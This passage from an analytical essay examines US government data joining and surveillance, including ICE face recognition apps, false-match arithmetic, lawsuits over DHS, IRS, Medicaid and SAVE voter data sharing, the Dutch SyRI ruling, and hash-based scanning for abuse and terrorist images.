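An internal DHS document that Cox obtained describes a plan to give local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, a second app for checking a person's immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) identifies the app as the ICE Task Force Module and reports that the plan covers over 1,200 departments in 32 states, with a gallery of 250 million DHS images. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to an ICE face recognition app by June 2026.

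Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they have no training to make. It would also extend the capability from border agents, who meet people crossing a border, to local officers, who meet drivers, witnesses and victims of crime. Local rules may prevent this in some places. Illinois bars its own police from using such an app, according to a Chicago Sun-Times headline that EPIC cites, but the state's rule did not stop federal agents from using Mobile Fortify in Chicago.

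### How a larger gallery changes the errors

Moving a search from the gate to the street also changes how often it makes mistakes, even if the software stays the same. Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. It reports a match when the score is above a threshold that the operator sets. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that score above that threshold.

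Suppose the software wrongly matches photos of two different people once in every million comparisons. If someone who is not on the flight walks up to a gate with a gallery of 300 passengers, the software makes 300 comparisons. The expected number of false matches is 300 × 0.000001, or 0.0003, so about one such impostor in 3,300 would get through. Now suppose an agent photographs someone on the street who has no photo in a gallery of 200 million. At the same error rate, the software would return about 200 million × 0.000001, or 200, false matches, because it makes so many more comparisons.

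A competent operator would raise the threshold rather than run a search that returned 200 wrong people. The table shows the expected number of false matches from one search for a person who is not in the gallery.

| Photos in the gallery | False match rate of 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 0.000000075 |
| 200 million | 200 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
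| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The last column is roughly what the best software can achieve in good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of face recognition software. In its one-to-many tests, it sets the threshold so that only 3 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery return anyone. Its largest gallery has 12 million people, so this amounts to a false match about once in 4 billion comparisons. With good police photos, the leading programs still find well over 95 percent of the people in the gallery at that threshold.

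So the figure of 200 is far too pessimistic as a forecast for Mobile Fortify. At a rate of one false match in 4 billion comparisons, with 200 million photos in the gallery, about one in 20 searches for people who aren't in it would return a wrong name. If agents made 100,000 searches and a tenth were for such people, they would get about 500 wrong names. DHS has told reporters that the app uses a high threshold, but nobody outside the department can work out the real number without knowing what that threshold is.

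Identification is less reliable on the street than in the test. A stricter threshold misses more of the people who are in the gallery, especially when a photo is blurred, badly lit or taken from the side, and an agent may be tempted to keep searching until the program returns a match. Error rates also differ between groups. NIST found in 2019 that, for many programs, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common among some ethnic groups than others. For a person whose rate is ten times the average, one wrong name in 20 searches becomes roughly one in two or three.

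A system can also return a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces whether or not any of them passes a threshold. Detectives sometimes want this because they can investigate each lead and discard the bad ones. The right person will often be at the top if they are in the gallery. If they aren't, every name on the list is wrong, and in a gallery of 200 million the top one may look very much like the person being identified.

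A face match is weaker evidence on the street than at an airport gate. Nearly everyone who faces the camera at a gate is on the passenger list, and an employee can resolve any doubt by checking the passport. An agent on the street may have no document to compare and may not know whether the person should be in the gallery at all, yet a mistake there can lead to detention.

### Directive 026-11 and its withdrawal

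DHS had a rule against using face recognition in this way. Directive 026-11, issued on 11 September 2023, covered every use of face recognition in the department, as well as face capture, which means picking a face out of an image or video to collect it. It barred DHS from using either one to target anyone "solely for exercising their Constitutional rights", or for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring, surveillance or tracking". It also let citizens opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement and prohibited enforcement action based on a face match alone.

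The DHS directive lasted 17 months. EPIC says DHS withdrew it between 14 and 19 February 2025, within a month of President Trump taking office. The evidence is indirect. Archived copies of the DHS website show the directive on 14 February and an error message on 19 February, and EPIC says the department has since acted as though the directive no longer applied.

DHS also dropped a 2016 policy at about the same time. The policy had allowed the department's mobile apps to collect personal information only if a DHS mission directly required it, and the department had to justify the collection in writing. By 25 February 2025 DHS had labelled the policy "archived" and possibly out of date. Mobile Fortify came into use a few months later.

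DHS's leaders could drop Directive 026-11 on their own, without having to give a reason or publish a notice, whereas ending the census confidentiality rule had taken an act of Congress. When they dropped the directive, the photos, the search software and the connections between databases were still in place.

EPIC says the directive would have prevented the scanning that came next. It probably would have prevented routine scans of passers-by, which are hard to describe as anything but indiscriminate. It is less clear that it would have prevented scans of people who follow agents' cars. Because of the word "solely", DHS could reply that it was investigating obstruction, and agents who wanted to scan someone could probably have found a second reason. The directive may have been most useful in practice as a text that officials inside the department could cite when they objected.

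### The lawsuits by EPIC and Illinois

EPIC and three US citizens sued DHS, ICE and CBP in a federal court in California on 24 July 2026. They allege that DHS has a secret policy of recording people who protest against immigration raids or watch them, and that the department used those records to punish the three citizens. They say this breaks the Privacy Act and the First Amendment.

Each of the three had been cleared for Global Entry, a programme that speeds up border crossings for travellers CBP considers low-risk. CBP keeps checking Global Entry members against the Automated Targeting System, even when they have no trip planned.

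| | Encounter, as alleged | Global Entry revoked | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicole Cleland, Minnesota | 10 January 2026: an agent whose car she had followed used her name and said he had "facial recognition" | 3 days later | Not restored when she sued |
| Jacquelyn Ivey, South Carolina | 18 November 2025: agents photographed her face, license plate and driver's license as she filmed them | 10 days later | Restored in March 2026, 13 days after a news story |
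| Anna Walker, California | 1 April 2026: agents boxed in her car and pointed phones at her face and plate | 5 days later | Restored the day after a reporter asked DHS about it |

The timing is the best evidence in the complaint. Three people lost their status within ten days of meeting agents, and all three say they had no other contact with law enforcement in between. Two got their status back soon after the press took an interest. But EPIC chose these plaintiffs because of what happened to them, so their cases can't show how often revocations follow such encounters.

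They also don't establish that face recognition caused the harm. Agents photographed Ivey's and Walker's license plates as well as their faces, and a plate is enough to find a car's owner. Even Cleland's agent could have learned her name from her plate before he mentioned faces. This may matter little to the plaintiffs, since a record created either way could have reached the system CBP uses to vet them. If their account is right, travel records helped agents identify people on the street, and what those people did there then affected how the government treated them at the airport.

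EPIC also cites incidents elsewhere. Agents sent to Minneapolis received a memo with instructions to collect pictures, license plates and identification of "agitators, protestors, etc." in "one consolidated form". In a separate lawsuit in Maine, an observer alleges that an agent filming her said "we have a nice little database" and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist. According to Reuters, two ICE officials said the department was keeping protesters' names, photos and license plates in an internal database.

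DHS defends the practice as ordinary law enforcement. In April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, answered a congressman's questions in a letter that EPIC quotes. He wrote that agents had collected information at protests to identify people who might be obstructing ICE's work. He confirmed that agents record biographic and biometric details of people they deal with, including some they don't arrest, and that ICE treats these as official government records. DHS has also told reporters that legal authorities and privacy oversight govern the use of Mobile Fortify, and that the app searches only limited sets of border data. That last claim seems to conflict with Cox's description of an app that searches many government databases.

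Much of the case will probably depend on the Privacy Act's exception for authorized law enforcement activity. If following an agent's car at a distance counts as possible obstruction, DHS can argue that a record of the driver falls within the exception. EPIC answers that Congress did not intend the exception to allow files on people merely exercising their rights. EPIC also argues that if DHS has begun keeping a new kind of record about a new group of people, it should have announced this in the Federal Register and invited comments, whatever its reasons.

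Illinois and Chicago had sued earlier, on 12 January 2026, over Operation Midway Blitz, a campaign of immigration arrests that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges a wide range of practices, including the use of tear gas, arrests without warrants, and the capture and retention of people's biometric data without their consent. The state and city allege that the biometric policy exceeds the agencies' legal powers and that the operation as a whole interferes with the state's right to govern itself.

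The government moved to dismiss the case in March, and Judge Sara Ellis heard argument in September, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. She dismissed it on 30 November because Illinois and Chicago had not shown standing, the right to bring the claim. Many agents had left before they sued, and any future misconduct was speculation. Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, quotes a report saying that Ellis "does not condone" what the administration did and that the plaintiffs have until 1 February to refile. They would need to challenge policies that the government is actively enforcing. Ellis also relied on an appeals court's decision to throw out her earlier limits on agents' use of force, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

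The ruling therefore left open whether the face scans were lawful, but it shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule on use through the courts. The operation had largely wound down by the time the state's lawyers filed their complaint, while the photos agents took may remain in DHS's systems until about 2040. EPIC's plaintiffs may have an easier time establishing standing because they are complaining about their own records, and one of them still had not regained her Global Entry membership.

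### TSA's checkpoints

TSA's one-to-one matching, which compares a passenger's face with the photo on their ID, looks much safer than searching a database to identify someone, and passengers can decline the photo. But someone still has to make sure that the images aren't transferred to systems that shouldn't have them.

DHS's inspector general audited TSA's face matching and published a summary dated September 2026. The audit found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), but the details are classified. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a company supplying the checkpoint equipment could extract images of travellers' passports and driver's licenses without TSA knowing.

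That finding concerns what the company could do and doesn't show that it took anything, but it still weakens the case for trusting the design. A checkpoint that compares two photos and discards them can't be used to identify people later, but if a supplier can copy the ID images, it could assemble a gallery that TSA never meant to create. In early October the inspector general also reported weak controls on access to TSA's computer systems, which could let an attacker into its networks and sensitive information (Wilkinson, 2026, *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*). An attacker would not be bound by TSA's promises about how it uses the photos.

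## Fraud detection and the joining of government records

Border officers collected most of the photos that immigration agents now search on the street, and both groups work for the same department. Other agencies hold records of people's earnings, medical care and home addresses, and separate laws restrict who may see them. The reason governments usually give for joining such records is a good one, to detect fraud.

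### How record matching finds fraud

Record matching compares two files to find people who appear in both or whose details conflict, which neither file can show alone. A benefits office can compare its list of recipients with a file of deaths to find payments going to dead people, or with employers' wage reports to find people who work while claiming to be unemployed.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that the government made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year, including about $135 billion in overpayments. Not all of this is fraud, because the total includes payments to eligible people with incomplete paperwork. The office separately estimated, using data from 2018 to 2022, that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

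Some fraud is almost impossible to find without joining records. During the pandemic, criminals used one person's Social Security number to claim unemployment benefits in several states, and each state saw a single ordinary claim. When the Labor Department's inspector general compared the states' files, he found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments. These included payments on claims filed in more than one state under the same number, and on claims filed under the numbers of dead people and federal prisoners.

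Suppose a state pays $1,000 a month to a million people, 2,000 of whom have died without the benefits office knowing. The office matches recipients' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers against a death file, which contains 1,900 of the dead. The match also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the 998,000 living recipients, or 499 people, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a number or recorded the wrong spouse's death. About one in five of the 2,399 flags is therefore wrong.

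If the office stops every flagged payment at once, it saves $1.9 million a month, but 499 living people lose their income. If it writes to everyone first and waits a month for replies, it pays out another $1.9 million, though it can recover some of that from the dead people's banks. At worst, the delay costs about $3,800 for each living person it protects. Someone living on $1,000 a month could lose their home in the time it takes to correct a mistaken stop, though a budget office might still think the delay expensive.

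The flags also become less reliable as the matching succeeds. By the next month the office has removed the 1,900 dead, and perhaps 150 more recipients have died. If nobody has corrected the file, the same 499 living people are flagged again, and now more than three-quarters of the flags are wrong.

The Social Security Administration receives more than three million death reports a year and says that less than a third of one percent are mistaken. That could still mean close to 10,000 living people wrongly recorded as dead each year. Their benefits stop, and because other organisations rely on the agency's death records, a bank may also freeze their accounts. They then have to prove to each organisation separately that they are alive.

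A wage match can go wrong even when it finds the right person. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ended in 2019, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they truthfully reported earning nothing. The government unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people this way.

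### What the Computer Matching Act requires

In 1977 the US health and welfare department compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to look for civil servants who were claiming benefits illegally. Other agencies copied the method. Critics objected that the government was searching everyone's records without suspecting anyone in particular. In 1988 Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which amended the Privacy Act. It allows matching on several conditions:

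1. The agencies sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved, the expected savings, and when they will destroy the data.
2. A Data Integrity Board, made up of the agency's own senior officials, approves the agreement, normally after seeing an estimate of costs and benefits.
3. The agency notifies Congress and publishes a notice in the Federal Register at least 30 days before matching begins.
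4. If a match counts against someone, the agency normally has to check the information independently, tell the person, and allow time to contest it before cutting a payment.
5. The agreement expires after 18 months, and the board can extend it once for up to a year.

The fourth condition would protect the 499 living people in the example. The fifth is unusual because most agencies, once they have connected two systems, never have to justify the connection again.

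But the Act covers only matches that check eligibility for federal benefits, recover debts owed to benefit programmes, or compare federal payroll records, and it exempts various matches for tax and law enforcement. An agency that searches another agency's files for an immigrant's home address isn't checking eligibility for benefits, so it can argue that it owes the person no notice and no chance to reply, even though a mistake could harm them far more than losing a month's benefits.

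### The 2025 order on information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". An information silo is a store of records that other offices can't reach. The order told agency heads to give officials chosen by the president access to all unclassified records, to share and combine records between agencies, and to remove internal rules that hindered this, as far as the law allowed. It also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

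The pandemic fraud supports the order, since the states lost billions partly because they couldn't see each other's claims. But the word "silo" makes every separation of records sound like bad administration. Some records are separate for that reason, such as those held in two computer systems that can't exchange files. Congress kept others apart on purpose, so that people would report their income honestly or go to a doctor without worrying about who else might find out.

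#### Tax records

Immigrants without legal status can pay income tax using a special taxpayer number, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long encouraged them to do so by promising confidentiality. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress tightened after Watergate, forbids the IRS to disclose tax information unless an exception applies. One exception lets an agency request certain information for a criminal investigation if it supplies the taxpayer's name and address. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS signed an agreement that relied on this exception. ICE then asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

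The purpose had changed from collecting tax to finding people to deport. Fraud had little to do with it, since an immigrant who files an honest return under their own taxpayer number has not cheated the tax service.

Courts ruled separately on the agreement and on how the agencies carried it out. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the agreement, holding that the exception could cover addresses. But Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had already halted the sharing in November 2025, and in February she found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by giving ICE addresses without making sure that ICE had supplied one first. A judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the addresses it had received.

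The requirement to supply an address made the exception poorly suited to mass searches, because an agency that already has someone's correct address seldom needs to ask for it. The rule failed at first because the IRS didn't apply it, and the court orders came after the IRS had handed over the data.

#### Medicaid records

Medicaid pays for the health care of people with low incomes. It also pays hospitals for emergency treatment of some immigrants who can't enrol in the full programme. States send records of patients and claims to the federal health department so it can run the programme and check the bills. In June 2025 the department gave DHS data from several states, and in July it agreed to let ICE search the records of about 79 million people for identities and addresses.

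After a group of states sued, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of their data in August 2025, partly because the agencies had reversed a longstanding policy without properly explaining why. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status, because another statute authorized it. He still barred the sharing of medical information and of data on citizens and lawful permanent residents.

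This result is narrower than either side wanted, and it is probably right under the statute. But the address is what an arrest team needs. A patient may reasonably worry less about ICE reading their diagnosis than about a hospital visit leading agents to their home.

#### Palantir's role

A list of addresses is of little use until software connects it with other records, and Palantir supplies much of that software. ICE has used Palantir's case management system for more than a decade, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps select people for deportation and track their cases. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that another Palantir tool, ELITE, which gets some of its addresses from the health department, shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each, and scores how likely an address is to be current.

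The same software can carry records in the other direction, from immigration agents to border officers. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) reports that court records from the Maine observer's lawsuit show how ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's screening at the border. Kimery also reports that Palantir is expanding its case management, biometrics and analytics in a shared data store.

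Palantir replies that it doesn't own or collect the data, and that its customers decide who may see what. It also points out that its software can restrict access and log every search. Such controls can enforce a rule better than a written policy, but the agency sets the permissions and can widen them without building anything new.

### SAVE and the voter rolls

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is DHS's system for checking immigration status. Congress created it in 1986 so that benefits offices could check noncitizens' applications. In March 2025, five days after the order on silos, President Trump signed another order telling DHS to help election officials check the citizenship of registered voters. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the changes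 that followed.

| | SAVE before 2025 | SAVE after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | Mainly DHS immigration records | Social Security records as well |
| How an office looks someone up | By a DHS identifier, such as an alien registration number | Also by a full or partial Social Security number |
| Who it can usually check | People with immigration records | Many US-born citizens too |
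| Size of a request | One person | A whole list |

A state election office now uploads voters' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to DHS, which passes them to the Social Security Administration. That agency reports whether each detail matches its files and whether the person is listed as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead, and DHS returns a result to the state. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number and the agency finds a match, DHS gets the full number for its own records. DHS can therefore learn something new about voters each time a state checks its voter list.

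Social Security's citizenship data can be good enough for running a pension program but too unreliable for deciding who may vote. The data are often out of date for people who got a Social Security number before they became citizens. These people didn't have to report the change, since it wouldn't necessarily affect their benefits. One voter in the case tried to correct the record and couldn't. The Social Security Administration itself warned that its citizenship data were accurate "for SSA's program purposes" but might not be current for other uses.

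After federal records misclassified some citizens, Texas officials told them to prove their citizenship and cancelled some of their voter registrations, according to the D.C. Circuit. One newly naturalized woman lost her registration without knowing it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026).

Hutzler (2026), in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*, quotes the administration's claim that states made some 60 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026. If the system wrongly failed to confirm one citizen in every 10,000 checks, that would be 6,000 citizens. Since noncitizens seldom register, false flags could easily make up a large share of all flags, much as they did in the second month of the death match.

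The government's reply deserves weight because states have a legitimate interest in knowing that the people on their rolls are eligible. The older SAVE was awkward for this because it couldn't search by Social Security number or check a list of people. In its application to the Supreme Court, quoted by Law & Crime, the government described the changes as "the improvement of a system" that handles millions of requests a week, some of them to keep ineligible people off benefits. An unconfirmed result is supposed to start an inquiry, including a request to the voter for proof, rather than end a registration by itself.

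#### The rulings on SAVE

The League of Women Voters, EPIC and several citizens sued in September 2025. DHS published its Privacy Act notice for the changed system only afterwards, on 31 October, and the Social Security Administration published its own on 12 November. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington set aside both notices and the changed system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026). She held that DHS had no statutory authority for the changes and that they violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. She wrote that the agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" the private information of millions of Americans (quoted in The Journal).

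On 4 September, the appeals court voted two to one against suspending her ruling. A major reason was that the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing.

Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended the ruling, with three justices dissenting. The suspension lasts until the appeals are over, according to the docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority said the government must respond when election officials ask it to verify citizenship. It also said the lower court had kept the government from using the program it thought best for the task, according to Lotz (2026), in *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government from waiting. She also found nothing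 that overrode the confidentiality rules in the Social Security Act, according to Knutson (2026), in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*.

The system is running even though the only court to decide the case in full found it unlawful. Jackson took some comfort from a federal law that bars most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but that protection ended with the November midterms.

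#### The Justice Department's voter-data policy

The Justice Department had meanwhile been collecting voter rolls itself. It demanded complete files, including driver's license and Social Security numbers, from 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied. The department gave the files to DHS to run through SAVE and arranged to share them with ICE's investigative arm for possible criminal cases. Participating states agreed to remove voters within 45 days of the department flagging them. *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026) gives the fullest account. It was published by Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer.

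On 9 October 2026 Sooknanan struck down this policy too. She found that none of the three voting laws cited by the department authorized it, and that the department had not properly considered the risk of misidentifying citizens. The department had tried to fit the files into an existing records system by treating everyone on a state's roll as a "subject" of a voter-fraud investigation, a reading she called "nonsensical".

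Under this argument, an agency could extend a notice written for suspects to nearly every adult in the country, because registering to vote would make someone the subject of an investigation.

The decision also covers files that states had handed over willingly, so the Justice Department can no longer use them for the nationwide programme. But states can still run their own rolls through SAVE, as Rivas notes.

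The department has separately sued states to force them to hand over their rolls. By June 2026 it had sued 30 states and the District of Columbia, and had lost nine of those cases and won none, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The administration has also tried to use the joined data, and a tool meant for checking benefit claims, to help decide whose ballots the Postal Service would carry. A March 2026 order told DHS to compile a list of citizens eligible to vote and told the Postal Service to accept ballots only from people on such lists (Axios, *Supreme Court upholds Trump's order to overhaul mail-in ballots*, 2026). The Supreme Court let that order stand in August, but in September it struck down the Postal Service's rule on mail-in voting, Lotz reports.

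### Financial records and traffic stops

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and other data to pick out drivers, then ask local police to stop them. The drivers are not suspected of any specific crime. Border Patrol, which is part of Customs and Border Protection, calls the units Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams.

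Kyle Olson was driving across Montana when local officers stopped him, supposedly over an obstructed license plate, and charged him with drunk driving. During his case he received a DHS document written by a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team. According to passages reproduced by Cushing (2026), a writer for the technology blog Techdirt, the agent wrote that "law enforcement-sensitive systems" had suggested financial patterns commonly associated with drug crime. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* notes that a second team, in Laredo, Texas, has also reviewed financial records and passed information to local police.

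Cushing concludes that the government is feeding bank records into an algorithm in bulk. That may be true, but the document shows only that an agent reviewed financial information in police databases, and that information could have been a list of reports on suspicious transactions. Olson's case doesn't show that the method works either, because a drunk-driving charge doesn't confirm a prediction about drugs.

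The agent's phrase doesn't identify which databases the team used. One known database of this kind is the Transaction Record Analysis Center (TRAC), though nobody has publicly tied it to Olson's stop. Arizona built TRAC to fight money laundering, using at least 140 subpoenas to money transfer companies that the ACLU of Florida calls illegal. By 2021 it held 145 million records and had become a general search tool for the police. By then, 12,000 people in 600 law enforcement agencies could search it without a warrant, according to *Challenging the Warrantless Bulk Surveillance of Money Transfer Records*, published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers.

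A benefits office has to tell people about a match before acting on it. But a driver stopped for an obstructed plate has no reason to suspect that a financial search came first, so they can't correct a wrong inference drawn from it. Olson found out because prosecutors charged him and the document came out in his case. A driver whom the police stop, search and let go would probably never find out.

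### SyRI and the court in The Hague

The Netherlands passed a law specifically for a system that joined government records to try to detect fraud. The system, called SyRI (System Risk Indication), let the government combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing, education and health insurance. A city and several national agencies could ask to jointly examine a neighbourhood. A separate body replaced people's names with codes, joined the files and ran a secret risk model on them. It restored names only for the people the model flagged, and government analysts then examined those people more closely. The authorities used SyRI mainly in poorer areas.

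Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state may interfere with that right for a legitimate purpose, but only as far as necessary, and must strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion.

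The court agreed that welfare fraud does serious damage and that the state may use new technology against it. It also held that a government that adopts such technology has a special responsibility to get the balance right. It weighed the benefits against the amount and variety of data, and against the fact that a risk report could affect someone's life even though it wasn't proof of fraud.

Much of the court's remaining reasoning concerned secrecy. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check how the model worked or whether it treated immigrants and poor people unfairly, which was a real danger in a system used on poor neighbourhoods. Nobody had a duty to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data, so those it cleared might never learn of it, and those it flagged had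 little means of challenging the result. The law also didn't require an independent reviewer to decide beforehand whether each project needed so much data. Because the safeguards were so weak, the court found the intrusion disproportionate even though the names were coded.

In the American cases, Judges Kollar-Kotelly, Chhabria and Sooknanan mostly asked whether a statute allowed an agency to share or use particular records. The Hague court was able to consider the whole joined system, including what it could reveal and whom it would affect, even though parliament had approved it. A town that joined too many systems would be more likely to fail the Dutch test. The American test is more predictable, but an agency can combine many records by passing it separately for each transfer.

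The Dutch government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Less than a year later the cabinet resigned over a separate scandal, in which the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded ruinous repayments. But in December 2022 the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports reported that the authorities had kept using a slightly altered version of SyRI's approach in vulnerable neighbourhoods.

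Parliament was also working on a broader data-sharing law, which critics called "Super SyRI". The law lets named partnerships of public bodies, and in some cases private companies, combine personal data to fight organized crime, money laundering and other serious problems. The Dutch data protection authority urged the Senate in 2021 to reject it, warning of mass surveillance. The Senate passed it in 2024, after the government added safeguards, and it took effect in 2025. The Hague court's ruling did not rule out such a law, because the court rejected the SyRI law for its weak safeguards and did not forbid the state to join the files.

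## Scanning for child abuse images and its extension to other content

Internet companies use software to compare users' pictures with a list of forbidden images. They began with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, and later used the same method on terrorist propaganda. Governments have argued for several years about extending scanning to encrypted messages.

### How hash matching works

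Hash matching recognizes a known image by comparing short digital fingerprints, called hashes. A hash used to check a download changes completely if one pixel changes, so it would miss a resized copy. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves a picture. The best-known one is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It shrinks a picture to a small greyscale version, divides that into a grid, and records how sharply the brightness changes in each part. The result is a string of 144 numbers.

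Fourteen computer security researchers, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe how a company uses such hashes on its servers:

1. A child protection body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, collects confirmed abuse images. It has legal cover to keep them, whereas a company that finds one has to report it and destroy it.
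2. The body turns each image into a hash and gives the company the list of hashes.
3. When a user uploads a picture, the company's software computes its hash.
4. The software looks for that hash on the list. PhotoDNA counts two hashes as a match if their numbers are close enough.
5. A human reviewer can check the picture, and the company reports a confirmed match.

The third and fourth steps work the same way whatever the pictures show. If someone adds the hash of a political cartoon to the list, the software will find copies of it. An engineer at the company probably wouldn't notice, because one string of 144 numbers looks much like another. (Abelson and colleagues cite work showing that a PhotoDNA hash can yield a thumbnail 26 pixels wide, sometimes clear enough to identify a face, but few people would think to try.) The software is thus a general capability for finding any known picture,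 and the choice of list is a rule on its use. If the reviewer's employer objects to searching for cartoons, the human check helps to enforce that rule, because a reviewer who expects an abuse image and sees a cartoon will know that something is wrong.

Hash matching can't find a picture that nobody has catalogued, so companies train machine-learning software on examples to recognise new pictures of the same kind. This software can make mistakes that hash matching can't. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. Kashmir Hill described the case in *The New York Times* in 2022.

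### Reports and rescues

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, nearly all of them from internet companies. Part of the drop came from a change that let companies combine related reports.

These totals are a poor measure of how many children are in danger. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of what it had reported in two months of 2020. Removing another copy of a video still matters to the person in it, who may have been trying for years to get it off the internet, but it seldom leads police to a new victim. Abelson and colleagues complain that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports end in an investigation or a conviction.

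In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed about 20,000 to local police. That year British police arrested or formally interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Not all of these cases began with a scan, but if even a quarter did, scanning would have helped protect more than 2,000 children. That is a large benefit, and opponents of scanning need to address it.

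### GIFCT's terrorist content database

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Islamic State was posting execution videos, and a video that one company removed would soon reappear on another's site. The companies used the same method as the child protection lists but built a separate list. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database.

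According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), a member company that finds terrorist material can add its hash to the group's shared database if the material fits GIFCT's categories. Other members' software can then flag copies. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own rules, so removal isn't automatic.

The categories have grown several times. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. In March 2019 a white supremacist live-streamed his murder of worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He belonged to no group on the list, so GIFCT began accepting material from attackers who film their own violence. GIFCT then published outside researchers' proposals for widening the database further (GIFCT, 2021), and afterwards it added attackers' manifestos and branded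 propaganda in formats such as PDFs.

GIFCT now describes its categories as based on behaviour. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, and 92 percent of the hashes had a behavioural label. About three-quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, while only 2 percent were for imminent, credible threats. Anyone can check whether a group is on a UN list, but deciding whether a picture glorifies terrorism takes judgement, and the public can't check those decisions because it can't see the pictures.

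Other members can comment on whether a hash belongs in the database. By the end of 2025 they had done so for about 2 percent of the hashes, the same share that GIFCT (2025) gave for a year earlier. GIFCT says the vast majority of these comments agreed with the label, which is mildly reassuring, but about 98 percent of the hashes have no recorded second opinion. Mistakes can be harmful here because the same footage may serve as both propaganda and evidence. Abelson and colleagues point out that services that simply take down footage of war crimes deprive journalists and human rights lawyers of it.

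Each expansion had a good reason, and few people would want the Christchurch video to circulate just because its maker was not on the original list. GIFCT discloses the changes in its public reports, so they are hardly imperceptible in Koops's sense. But the database now covers much more than its original rule allowed, and no government ordered the expansions.

### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

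All of this scanning took place on companies' servers, where the companies could already read what users uploaded. End-to-end encryption prevents companies from reading messages on their servers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

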